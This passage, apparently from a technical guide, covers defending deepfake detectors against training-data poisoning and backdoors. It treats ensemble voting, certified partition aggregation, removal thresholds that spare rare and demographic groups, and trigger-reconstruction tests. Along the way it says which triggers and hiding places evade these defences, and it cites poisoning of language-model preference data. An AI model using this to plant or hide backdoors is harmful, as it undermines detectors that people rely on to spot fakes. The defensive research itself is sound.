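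Clean-label triggers are the biggest gap in this approach. The face is real and its label is correct, so a good detector's prediction should match the label, and adding more good detectors doesn't help. In feature collision the label is also correct, but a detector built on the targeted network may still contradict it. Detectors built on other networks would probably match the label and outvote that detector. For this attack, a split between the two groups is more informative than the majority vote.

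### Vision-language models as voters

A voting model can look for the trigger instead of classifying the face as real or fake. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial vision-language models (Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1) to look for suspicious changes in training images. Such models take an image and a question and answer in text. The team tested 100 images from each of three datasets, two of faces and one of everyday objects, and flagged an image if at least three models reported something suspicious.

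The vote caught all 37 poisoned images. It also flagged 5 of 90 clean images from PubFig and 1 of 83 from LFW, both face datasets, and 2 of 90 from CIFAR-10. On its own, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either face dataset, so voting made the result slightly worse there. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean PubFig images and missed 3 of the 10 poisoned ones. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have flagged two or three clean PubFig images instead of five. The models may therefore share errors, but there are too few images to establish this.

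This is encouraging for visible triggers, and newer models may well do better. But one of the attacks used make-up as its trigger, and the prompt listed lipstick, blush and eyeshadow among the things to look for, which made the test easier. With only 37 poisoned images, the perfect score is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

The task was face recognition, where every untouched image is an ordinary photograph. In a deepfake training set, models prompted to look for "any digital modification" should also flag most of the correctly labelled fakes, so a developer could use that prompt only on the "real" class. All five models would probably miss a trigger that changes each pixel by two brightness levels. Cost also matters, because checking Cao and Gong's largest training set with five models would take about 4.7 million queries.

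### Voting on predictions

When poison can't be found, the developer can still limit how many models it reaches. Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced, works as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training sample and use it to assign the sample to one of $k$ partitions. The assignment depends only on the sample itself.
2. Train one model on each partition, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of samples, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
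3. Classify a new file with all $k$ models and return the most common label.

An inserted sample changes one partition, hence one model and at most one vote. Moving one vote from the winning label to the other narrows the gap by two. If the labels have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the result can't change as long as the attacker inserts no more than

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

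samples, where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winning label and 1 if it goes to the other.

If 250 models vote 190 to 60 for "fake", changing 65 votes produces a tie at 125. The answer therefore withstands 65 inserted samples if ties count as "fake", and 64 otherwise. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and inserting another, which can affect two partitions, so the same vote withstands only 32 altered samples.

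The guarantee also holds when the developer starts with a training set that may already be poisoned. If models trained on that set vote 190 to 60, and the attacker inserted at most 64 samples, then models trained without those samples would have reached the same verdict. That verdict may still be wrong. For a triggered fake, the protection assumes that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data, as Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

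### The guarantee and published attacks

Even a unanimous vote among $k$ models withstands only about $k/2$ insertions. If the attacker's samples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of $n$ training samples, the developer needs at least $2\varepsilon n$ models, and the average number of samples per model is at most

$$\frac{n}{k} \le \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$$

The limit is 500 samples at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 50 at 1% and 10 at 5%, however large the training set is. For altered samples, the limits are half as high. The table applies this to attacks that altered existing samples and assumes that all the models vote the same way.

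| Attack | Altered samples | Models needed | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard patch (Cao and Gong) | about 47,000 of 933,000 faces | about 187,000 | 5 faces |
| Passcode trigger without auxiliary images (Yuan and colleagues) | 1,000 of 20,000 images | 4,000 | 5 images |
| Optimised faint pattern, smallest budget (Sun and colleagues) | about 240 of 47,500 images | about 950 | 50 images |
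| Shift-sensitive pattern (Liang and colleagues) | 72 of 720 real videos | 288 | 2 or 3 real videos |

A deepfake detector trained on only five faces is unlikely to be useful, so the guarantee can't cover attacks of this size. It can cover much smaller ones, such as the 50 images in Murphy's feature collision experiments. If the attacker added those images to the training set, 100 unanimous models would be enough for the guarantee to hold.

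For video data, the developer also has to partition whole videos instead of frames. If the hash separately assigned each of the 510 or so face crops from one poisoned FaceForensics++ video to one of 250 models, that video would reach about 218 of them, and the guarantee would be worthless. Partitioning by video solves this but leaves each model very little data. The 720 real training videos would average about three per model, and with random assignment about 14 models would get none.

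Splitting the training data among many models can also make detection worse for generators with few images. Pantsios and colleagues use at most 305 images per generator, so if the data were split among 250 models, each would train on about one image from a given generator. Most of the models might then vote "real" on that generator's fakes even if nobody had poisoned the data.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, measured how inaccurate models trained on such small partitions can be. The task was to sort linked items, only some of them labelled, into seven classes. Dividing the labels among 281 models left about four for each. With just 80 models, accuracy was already close to 40%, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels. The team's solution is to let each model label more items and train on its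 most confident answers. This would be risky for a deepfake detector, because a model trained on three videos could confidently label a new generator's fakes as real.

### What certification costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested their method on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German road signs. The median guarantee in the table is the number of changes at which half the test images are still certain to get the correct label.

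| Dataset and attack | Models | Median guarantee | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, insertions or removals | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Road signs, insertions or removals | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Road signs, insertions or removals | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions or removals | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, insertions or removals | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
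| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-10, using 250 models instead of 50 weakened the median guarantee because the individual models became so inaccurate that their votes were close. Nine insertions are also only 0.018% of that training set.

The results for label flips are far better because all the models share one feature network, trained without labels on all the images. Each model then only has to learn a simple classifier from its own labels. An attacker who could plant images might corrupt the shared network, so this guarantee covers only wrong labels.

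A deepfake detector with frozen pretrained features could have a similar advantage. If the pretrained network had never trained on the suspect data, each classifier would depend only on its own partition, and the guarantee would also cover planted images. It would not cover poison in the pretrained network. GenD looks like a good candidate because it trains so few weights, but it would still need enough videos per partition to learn what separates real from fake.

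Wang and Feizi tried partitioning on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with 3 partitions and 18.3% with 16. The loss was much smaller when the correct class only had to be among the 100 best guesses, which it was 97% of the time with one model and 83% with 16. A deepfake detector separates only two classes, which may be easier still, so these figures don't predict its loss. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the loss by training one model on a small fraction of the data, which takes little compute. If a detector trained on a sixteenth of the videos is poor, a vote among 16 such detectors will probably be poor too.

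### Protection beyond the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned sample can change a model's vote, but most attacks need many. Wang and Feizi therefore also measured the attack success rate (ASR) with far more poisoned images than the guaranteed limit, which is at most 8 for 16 models.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR, one model | ASR, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black square | 32 | 70% | 23% |
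| Large black square | 128 | 95% | 84% |
| Large black square | 384 | 98% | 97% |
| Single black pixel | 1,281 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Single black pixel | 3,843 | 81% | 2% |

Partitioning the training data reduces the number of poisoned examples each model receives, but not the poisoning rate. A model needs many examples to learn a single-pixel trigger but only a few to learn a large square. Faint triggers for deepfakes might therefore lose much of their effect, which would be valuable because they are also the hardest to see. Partitioning would probably not help against as many poisoned examples as Cao and Gong used, since each of 16 models would still receive about 2,900 faces with the chessboard trigger.

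Research on language models provides similar evidence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an attack on preference data, the examples used to teach a model which of two answers is better. In one setting, with 10% of the data manipulated, a vote among 20 models reduced the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5%.

### Overlapping training sets

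In bagging, each model trains on a random sample of the data, and the samples can overlap. If the attacker has replaced $r$ of $n$ items and each model draws $s$ items with replacement, the chance that a model draws at least one poisoned item is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^s$$

With 10 poisoned videos among 720 and 20 draws per model, each model has a 24% chance of drawing at least one poisoned video. The poison can therefore shift at most 24% of the votes on average, and it cannot change a label that leads by more than 49 percentage points. The developer can train only a limited number of models, so the vote shares are estimates and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

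Bagging also gave weaker guarantees in practice. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that partitioning certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned samples. Methods based on random selection, including bagging, certified less than 40%.

Wang and colleagues propose finite aggregation, which gives models overlapping training sets without using randomness. It splits the data into $kd$ small partitions and trains $kd$ models, using each partition in $d$ of them. Each model still trains on $1/k$ of the data, and a poisoned sample still reaches $1/k$ of the models. The guarantee improves because the method counts more carefully how many votes an attacker can change. If a partition reaches four models and one of them already votes for the wrong label, poisoning that partition can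 take at most three votes from the correct label, whereas the simpler guarantee assumes that all four could change.

With $k=50$ and $d=32$, this raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against 10 changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. But it took 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain on any of the three datasets was 4.8 percentage points.

Better voting rules may not add much more protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning (2022)* proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean samples to classify a file correctly, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate only about $N/m$ poisoned ones. If so, partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the least data. Developers would then gain more from detectors that learn from fewer examples.

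*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one can change its vote, and combines the results. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the median guarantee was 219 label flips with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000, so training hundreds of models may be unnecessary. Levine and Feizi reached a higher figure, 392, with 1,000 models and a different classifier.

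Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a partitioned ensemble of the same kind of model, which casts doubt on partitioning as a defence against label flips. But their calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't cover planted images or triggers.

### Splitting only the untrusted data

Gosch and colleagues prove a more general version of the guarantee, in which every model may use all the data known to be clean and only the samples that an attacker could have changed need to be split among the models. A detector developer could therefore give every model all the verified real media and the fakes made in-house. This would ease the shortage of data considerably and give each model examples from every generator that the developer can run.

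The developer can also split the untrusted data by source instead of by file. Pantsios and colleagues take about 58,000 real images from 25 news accounts. Each of five models could train on the images from five of these accounts, roughly 11,600 per model, along with all the trusted data. A hijacked account could then change only one model's vote, however many images it supplied. A 5–0 verdict would withstand two hijacked accounts, and a 4–1 verdict would withstand one. As with source caps, this works only if an attacker can't easily create new accounts that the developer would accept.

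Wang and Feizi mention a related method that splits the data by collection date, which limits an attacker who is active for only a short time. Partitions by source or date would be less alike than random ones, so the models trained on them might disagree more often on legitimate files. The developer would need to measure this disagreement before relying on the guarantee.

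## Setting the removal threshold without losing rare legitimate data

Most filters give each training sample a score, and the developer chooses the score above which to remove a sample. Suppose 5,000 samples in a training set of a million are poisoned. A filter catches 99.5% of the poisoned samples and wrongly removes 2% of the legitimate ones, which is close to the averages that Yang and colleagues report for SCR on CIFAR-10. It removes 4,975 poisoned samples and 19,900 legitimate ones, so four in five removals are mistakes.

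The reason is that legitimate samples are so much more numerous. If $\pi$ is the poisoning rate, $T$ the share of poison caught and $F$ the false removal rate, the share of removals that are really poison is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

With the same filter, 72% of removals are correct at a poisoning rate of 5%, 20% at 0.5% and 2.4% at 0.05%. For half of the removals to be correct, the false removal rate has to be about as low as the poisoning rate.

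Losing 2% of a large training set would do little harm if the losses were spread evenly, but they can be concentrated in a rare source. Suppose a set has 995,000 legitimate samples, 1,000 of them from a new generator. If the filter removes 400 of those 1,000 and 19,500 of the other 994,000, the overall false removal rate is 2%, but the new generator loses 40% of its samples.

SCR's losses of legitimate data were uneven in this way, since they probably fell almost entirely on the attacked class. After retraining, overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of a model trained with only the poison removed, but accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. The class figures are noisy, however, since a model trained on the complete original clean data also scored 2.5 to 6.2 points below that comparison model on this class.

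### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Many papers summarise a filter by its AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank poisoned samples above legitimate ones. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would remove half of the legitimate data. Thresholds with a false removal rate below 1% are often the only usable ones, but they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against BadReward, their attack on the pairs of images from which an image generator learns what people prefer. The planted images look harmless and people label them honestly, but in feature space they lie close to a concept that the attacker wants to promote, much as in feature collision. The best filter, based on Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 6.4% of the poison at a false removal rate of 1% and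 23.8% at 5%.

In the million-sample example, the 1% threshold would delete 320 poisoned samples and 9,950 legitimate ones. The poisoning rate would fall from 0.50% to 0.47%.

This gap can also occur outside BadReward. If the scores of poisoned and legitimate samples followed two normal distributions of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about 14% of the poison at a 1% false removal rate. It would need an AUROC of about 0.9995 to catch 99.5% at a 2% false removal rate. A filter with a higher AUROC can also catch less poison at a low false removal rate. Of two reward-score filters from Duan and colleagues, the one with the slightly higher AUROC (0.670 against 0.657) caught 1.1% of the poison at a 1% false removal rate, while the other caught 3.0%.

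Even the 0.81 may overstate the filter's performance. The poisoned images came from one generator, Flux.1, and the clean ones from 18, so Duan and colleagues suspect that the filter was partly detecting the generator rather than the poisoning. In a deepfake dataset, such a filter could score well in a test and then delete correctly labelled fakes from the same generator.

### Why rare samples are worth keeping

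In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a theoretical reason for keeping outliers. He treats each class as a mixture of many small groups, a few common and most rare. A learner may be unable to classify a group correctly until it has seen at least one example. In any training set, some groups appear exactly once, and the learner can't tell from that one sample whether the group will turn up again in future data or is so rare that learning it is pointless.

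Let $\alpha$ be a group's true share of the data and $n$ the number of training samples. Each group that appears once, and whose label the learner fails to fit, adds at least

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

to the expected error. This is the average true share of the groups that appear exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 samples and 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only ones from their group, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A learner that ignores these samples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy with ten classes. With two classes, guessing would get half of these groups right, so the loss would be about 4 points.

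The argument doesn't apply to every mislabelled sample. Isolated samples are difficult, but if a mislabelled sample is among many correctly labelled ones, the others show the right label and deleting the mislabelled one loses nothing.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets. They scored each image's memorisation by how much more often networks gave its label when they had trained on it than when they had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

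The losses were far more concentrated on CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a single training image clearly improved accuracy on a single test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced overall accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.5%, but reduced accuracy on the 888 affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Some of this effect is an artefact, because the most influential images were mostly near-duplicates of test images or came from the same photo series. But the influence was weaker in more than 80% of the pairs, and most of these pairs showed similar-looking subjects from different sources.

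A high memorisation score does not separate useful samples from useless ones. *SoK* (2023) explains that mislabelled samples and valuable rare ones both strongly affect the model's answers on those same samples, but only the valuable ones also improve its answers on others. A developer can therefore measure a rare sample's value only with test data from the same rare group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare samples can help with new combinations of features. For a detector, one such combination might be fakes from a known generator that an unusual app has recompressed.

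### The first samples of a new generator

The clearest case of a valuable outlier for a deepfake detector is the first batch of fakes from a new generator. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, designed a detector that adapts to new image generators from a few examples. Ten images from Doubao Seedream 4.0 raised detection performance from 20.4% to 73.1%. In a training set of a million samples, ten images are 0.001%, so the overall false removal rate would not reveal their loss.

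The benefit won't always be this large. *Fleet* uses a special adaptation step, and ten images mixed into an ordinary training run would probably help less. The benefit also depends on the detector's existing training data. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (Fontana and Diko, 2025) added generators to the training data in the order they appeared over seven years. The AUC on future generators stayed near 50%, so every new generator needed its own examples. The newer TwinD already ranks fakes from many unseen generators well, so it has less to gain from new examples.

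These samples are also the ones an outlier filter is most likely to remove. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) identifies images from unknown generators by fitting a density model to the features of known ones and rejecting images with low likelihood. An outlier filter for poison does almost the same calculation, so a sample with low likelihood can be either poison or a legitimate image from a new generator that the developer needs for training.

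### Demographic groups

Detectors already make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. According to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), a 2021 evaluation of three popular detectors found sizeable differences in error rates between racial groups, and the training sets consisted overwhelmingly of white people. *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) reports 81.6% accuracy on African American faces, 87.6% on white faces and 88.9% on Asian faces. Accuracy on women and men differed by less than a percentage point. The 81.6% figure could come from as few as 38 clips, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain.

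The ranking of demographic groups by detector performance also changes with the detector and the threshold. In one comparison in *FairTalking-Bench*, accuracy was lowest on Black faces and highest on white faces for nearly all of the eight generators. But the FTCN detector, at a threshold meant to flag only 0.1% of real videos, caught 45% of the fakes showing Black people and 33% of those showing white people, with overlapping margins of error. At the same threshold, it caught 43% of the fakes of men and 31% of those of women, but this difference disappeared at a looser threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

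The benchmark's developers also trained four detectors on balanced and imbalanced sets of the same size. Balancing raised the best detector's AUC only from 99.7% to almost 100%, but it raised the share of fakes caught at the 0.1% threshold from 79.9% to 97.8%. The other three detectors improved too, and so did all four in a repeat with smaller training sets. The sizes of these gains are unreliable, because the test set has only about 290 real videos and its few highest-scoring ones determine the 0.1% threshold. Still, a filter that removes more data from some groups than others would create this kind of imbalance, and the detector's AUC might hardly change.

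### What filtering does to small groups

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage for EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes samples whose effect on training differs from that of all the others. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which blond men are the smallest group. EPIc removed nearly all of the poisoned samples, but it removed images of blond men at about the same rate.

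The team compared ordinary EPIc with a version that they prevented from deleting any blond men.

| CelebA, backdoor attack | Smallest group protected | Ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst group | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Attack success rate | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Deleting the blond men from CelebA lowered accuracy on the worst group by 14 points and added almost no extra protection. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the difference is large compared with the variation between runs. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, which could be chance. CelebA is closer to a deepfake detector's training data because it contains faces, although hair colour is much easier to see than the traces of a deepfake. No one appears to have run an equivalent experiment on the training set of a deepfake detector.

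For filters that use a verified set, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest building that set with equal numbers from each group instead of a random sample, but they did not test this.

### When keeping everything is worse

A developer could avoid most of these losses by removing almost nothing, but a backdoor may need very few poisoned samples. The filter in the opening example misses 25, and in Wang and Feizi's experiments 32 were enough to make a large, obvious trigger work most of the time. In the SCR experiments, one attack on CIFAR-100 exceeded an ASR of 80% with 50 poisoned images out of 50,000. Those 50 made up a tenth of their class, though, and would be a much smaller share of a detector's class.

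Removing samples at random does not help either. When Yang and colleagues randomly deleted as many samples from each class as SCR had, the average ASR after retraining was still 60 to 94%.

Giving rare samples extra weight can be worse than just keeping them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, a method meant to help small groups. It trains one model, finds the training samples that model misclassifies, and repeats them many times when training a second model. On CelebA, it selected 96.7% of the smallest group for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poison. The attack success rate was 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the team kept the poison out of the repeated samples.

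They also prove that, under certain conditions, mislabelled samples from the easiest group have a higher loss than samples from any legitimate group. They conclude that loss can't separate poison from small groups. That is right for a method that repeats high-loss samples, since it will always repeat the poison too. But a filter that removes high-loss samples would remove the poison first, so the developer would only have to stop it before it removed the small groups. EPIc's results suggest that in practice poison and small groups overlap too much for this to work well.

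Mislabelled data also limits the long-tail argument. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can harm a model when many labels are wrong. Rarity alone therefore doesn't justify keeping a group of samples that are mostly mislabelled.

Attackers may hide poison in small groups because a few wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones, and because a careful developer may apply a looser threshold there. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) investigates why such attacks succeed more easily against some groups than others. Attackers may also want to harm a particular group. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poison that makes a classifier treat groups less equally while its overall performance stays the same. Hypothetically, an attacker could also exploit the filter without a backdoor,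 by planting files that make a new generator's fakes look suspicious so that the developer deletes the genuine examples of them too.

### Alternatives to deletion

The developer can reduce a flagged sample's weight in the training loss instead of deleting it. A weight of 0.1 keeps some information from a legitimate sample and limits the harm from a wrong label. Reducing the weight is weak protection against a backdoor, because the detector may still learn the trigger, but more slowly.

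A developer can set flagged samples aside, train without them and review them when there is more evidence. *Face-trace* (2026) does something similar to discover new generators. It stores images that match no known source, compares later arrivals with them and creates a new source when enough of them form a cluster. An outlier that looks suspicious may turn out to be the first of many fakes from a popular new app. Because an attacker can also submit many similar files, the developer should accept a cluster only if it includes files obtained from independent sources.

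A human reviewer would need about 415 hours to check the 24,875 samples that the filter in the opening example flags, at one minute each. It is quicker to sort the flagged files by source and generator and then trace a random sample from each group. Looking at the images is not enough. Three annotators judged each of 120 BadReward pairs, and they flagged only one when their verdicts were combined.

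Group-specific thresholds keep the filter from taking most of the legitimate samples it removes from one small group. The developer sets a separate threshold for each generator or camera so that the filter removes about the same share of verified samples from each. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes a related method that looks for unusual samples within each subgroup of each class instead of comparing all samples with the majority. The developer should assign groups using technical evidence and provenance, because an attacker could otherwise label poisoned samples as belonging to the group with the loosest threshold.

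Developers can often avoid losing rare data by replacing flagged files with new ones of the same kind. If the flagged files are supposedly fakes from a generator that the developer can run, making 1,000 verified replacements costs about $35 at the price mentioned earlier. The developer can then delete the originals and still have examples from that generator. Replacing genuine recordings from a rare camera or a small population costs far more, so these deserve the most careful review.

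The developer can also train the detector with and without a flagged group and compare the results on verified data. The 2022 fairness method does this repeatedly, removing a suspicious set from one subgroup at a time and testing the retrained model. Each version needs several training runs because results vary by chance. As with rejection on negative impact, the comparison requires verified data from the group in question and can't rule out a hidden trigger.

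### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Let $M(t)$ be the number of poisoned samples that the filter misses at threshold $t$, and $R_g(t)$ the number of legitimate samples it removes from group $g$. If a missed poisoned sample costs $C_m$ and a lost legitimate sample from group $g$ costs $C_g$, the total cost is

$$K(t) = C_m M(t) + \sum_g C_g R_g(t)$$

The developer can estimate it as follows:

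1. Take the largest plausible number of poisoned samples from the attacker's budget for each route.
2. Run the filter on verified samples from each group, leaving out any that helped to build the filter, and record the false removal rates.
3. Add known poison, made with several published attacks, to a copy of the data and record how much the filter catches.
4. Set $C_g$ for each group to the cost of replacing a sample, or higher if the sample can't be replaced.
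5. Calculate $K$ at several thresholds, then repeat with less favourable assumptions.

The table continues the example of a million samples, using invented rates. The penalty is 1 unit for each ordinary sample lost and 100 units for each poisoned sample missed. The last two rows give the total penalty when each sample lost from the rare group of 1,000 counts as 1 unit and as 200 units, respectively.

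| | Cautious threshold | Middle threshold | Aggressive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison caught | 90% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Poisoned samples missed | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| Ordinary samples lost (of 994,000) | 1,988 | 19,500 | 99,400 |
| Rare samples lost (of 1,000) | 100 | 400 | 800 |
| Cost, rare samples at 1 unit | 52,088 | **22,400** | 100,700 |
| Cost, rare samples at 200 units | **71,988** | 102,000 | 259,900 |

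The middle threshold does the least harm if every legitimate sample counts the same, but the cautious one does less once the rare samples are given a realistic value. The aggressive threshold is a poor choice either way, because it catches only 20 more poisoned samples than the middle one but removes another 80,300 legitimate ones.

Using the middle threshold for ordinary samples and the cautious one for the rare group would cost 42,000 if none of the poison resembled the rare group. If all of it resembled that group, the filter would miss 500 poisoned samples and the cost would rise to 89,500, more than if the cautious threshold were used for every sample. Looser thresholds for small groups therefore work best alongside source caps and provenance checks.

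The same costs give a rule for a single sample. Removing it is worthwhile if the probability that it is poisoned exceeds

$$\frac{C_g}{C_g + C_m}$$

which is about 1% for an ordinary sample and 67% for a rare one. A filter that is wrong four times in five can thus be good enough for ordinary data and far too inaccurate for rare data.

The result also depends on how likely an attack is. If the developer puts the chance at only one in ten, the expected loss from missed poison falls to a tenth. The cautious threshold then has the lowest expected loss even if rare samples are given the same weight as ordinary ones, at 7,088 units compared with 20,150 for the middle threshold.

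The weakest assumption is that every missed poisoned sample does the same harm. A backdoor may fail with 25 samples and work fully with 500, or it may work with both. The developer can test this by planting 25, 100 and 500 samples with a known trigger in trial runs and measuring the ASR. If 25 are enough, the middle threshold protects little better than the cautious one against that attack, and money for stricter filtering is better spent on controls at intake. If the backdoor needs several hundred, the middle threshold may be justified even when the rare samples it removes are valuable.

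### Which groups to report on

A report on a filter should give the number and share of samples removed from each generator, each combination of camera and platform, and each contributor. It should list the newest sources separately, since they are the most likely to look unusual. It should also break down removals by groups of people, mainly by age, gender, and race or skin tone, and for audio also by language and accent. For these groups, it should give the retrained detector's error rates at its operating threshold, separately for real and fake files.

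Error rates can be misleading when groups are very small. *FairTalking-Bench* divides people into 48 combinations of race, gender and age, which leaves about six fake identities per combination in its test set. With so few, the largest difference in error rates between groups reached 100% for two of the four detectors, compared with 22% and 31% with eight larger groups. Choosing the main groups before filtering and giving the counts beside each percentage avoids most of this problem.

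Even a small set of verified samples can reveal large losses. A filter that removes 40% of a group should flag about 20 of 50 verified samples from that group, while a filter that removes 2% should flag about one. Distinguishing a 1% removal rate from a 2% rate takes a few thousand verified samples.

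## Checking and repairing a detector that has already been trained

Filtering misses some poisoned samples even with a well-chosen threshold, and someone who buys a detector or downloads its weights may have no training data to filter. In both cases, the user can still test the detector by searching it for a trigger, checking how its answers on incoming files react to small alterations, or counting how many fresh fakes of a known kind it misses. Measuring accuracy on ordinary files does not help, because backdoors barely change it.

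### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, relies on the fact that a backdoor gives the detector a shortcut. A small pattern is enough to push any image into the attacker's class, whereas reaching another class should take a bigger change. For each class $c$, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign $c$ to a set of clean images $x$:

$$\min_{m,u}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot u),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

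The mask $m$ determines how much of each pixel the pattern $u$ replaces, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and the last term penalises large masks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which concerns backdoors in pretrained vision networks, uses $\lambda = 0.02$ and up to 300 steps per class.

The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the usual anomaly index, which is the distance between the smallest mask size and the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. A value above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. For example, if the median mask size is 100, the median absolute deviation is 8, and the smallest mask size is 20, the index is about 6.7.

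With two classes, this index always equals 1/1.4826, or 0.67, so it is useless for the same reason as SCR's class comparison. Han and colleagues therefore divided the size of the mask for "real" by the size of the mask for "fake" when they tested their natural triggers. A low ratio suggests a backdoor that makes fakes pass as real. The natural triggers gave higher ratios than most older triggers, so they were harder to find this way.

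The ratio has no obvious threshold, because a clean detector may also need a smaller change in one direction than in the other. A developer with enough trusted data could train several clean detectors of the same type to see which ratios are normal, but someone who has only the suspect detector can't do this.

A small mask can also appear for a class that nobody poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a pattern that works almost perfectly for such a class. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. For a deepfake detector, the search might similarly find a short piece of blending seam that makes any face count as fake, because the detector is supposed to learn that seams indicate fakes. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

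Triggers that vary from sample to sample are harder to find, because the search looks for one pattern that works on many images. The passcode trigger of Yuan and colleagues is different on every face, so there may be no such pattern.

### A test for two classes

In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) detect backdoors without comparing classes. They find the smallest change that flips the model's answer on one image, apply that change to other images of the same class, and record how many of them also flip. They repeat the search from random starting points until four attempts in a row flip no additional images. The average share of flipped images is the expected transferability (ET).

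For two random images, let $P_b$ be the probability that each image's change also flips the other, and $P_n$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases only one change carries over, and it is equally likely to be either image's. So

$$ET = P_b+\frac{1-P_b-P_n}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{P_b-P_n}{2}$$

Without a backdoor, the smallest change that flips one image's classification usually fails on other images, so $P_n$ is large and ET stays below one half. With a backdoor, the smallest change tends to be the trigger, which flips the classification of nearly every image. The threshold is therefore one half for any dataset or network.

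The team tested the method on pairs of classes from six datasets of small images, with only 20 clean images per class. It detected 136 of 145 models whose trigger was a faint added pattern and 103 of 105 whose trigger was a patch. The version for added patterns wrongly flagged none of the 145 clean models, but the version for patches flagged 14. A developer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would run both versions, and so would wrongly flag about one clean model in ten.

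The false alarm rate could be higher for deepfake detectors. Fakes from one generator share faint traces, and a small change that hides the traces in one fake may also hide them in others. ET could then exceed one half even for a detector with no backdoor, so the developer should check the threshold on clean detectors first. Like Neural Cleanse, ET is also weak against triggers that vary by sample.

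### Testing incoming files

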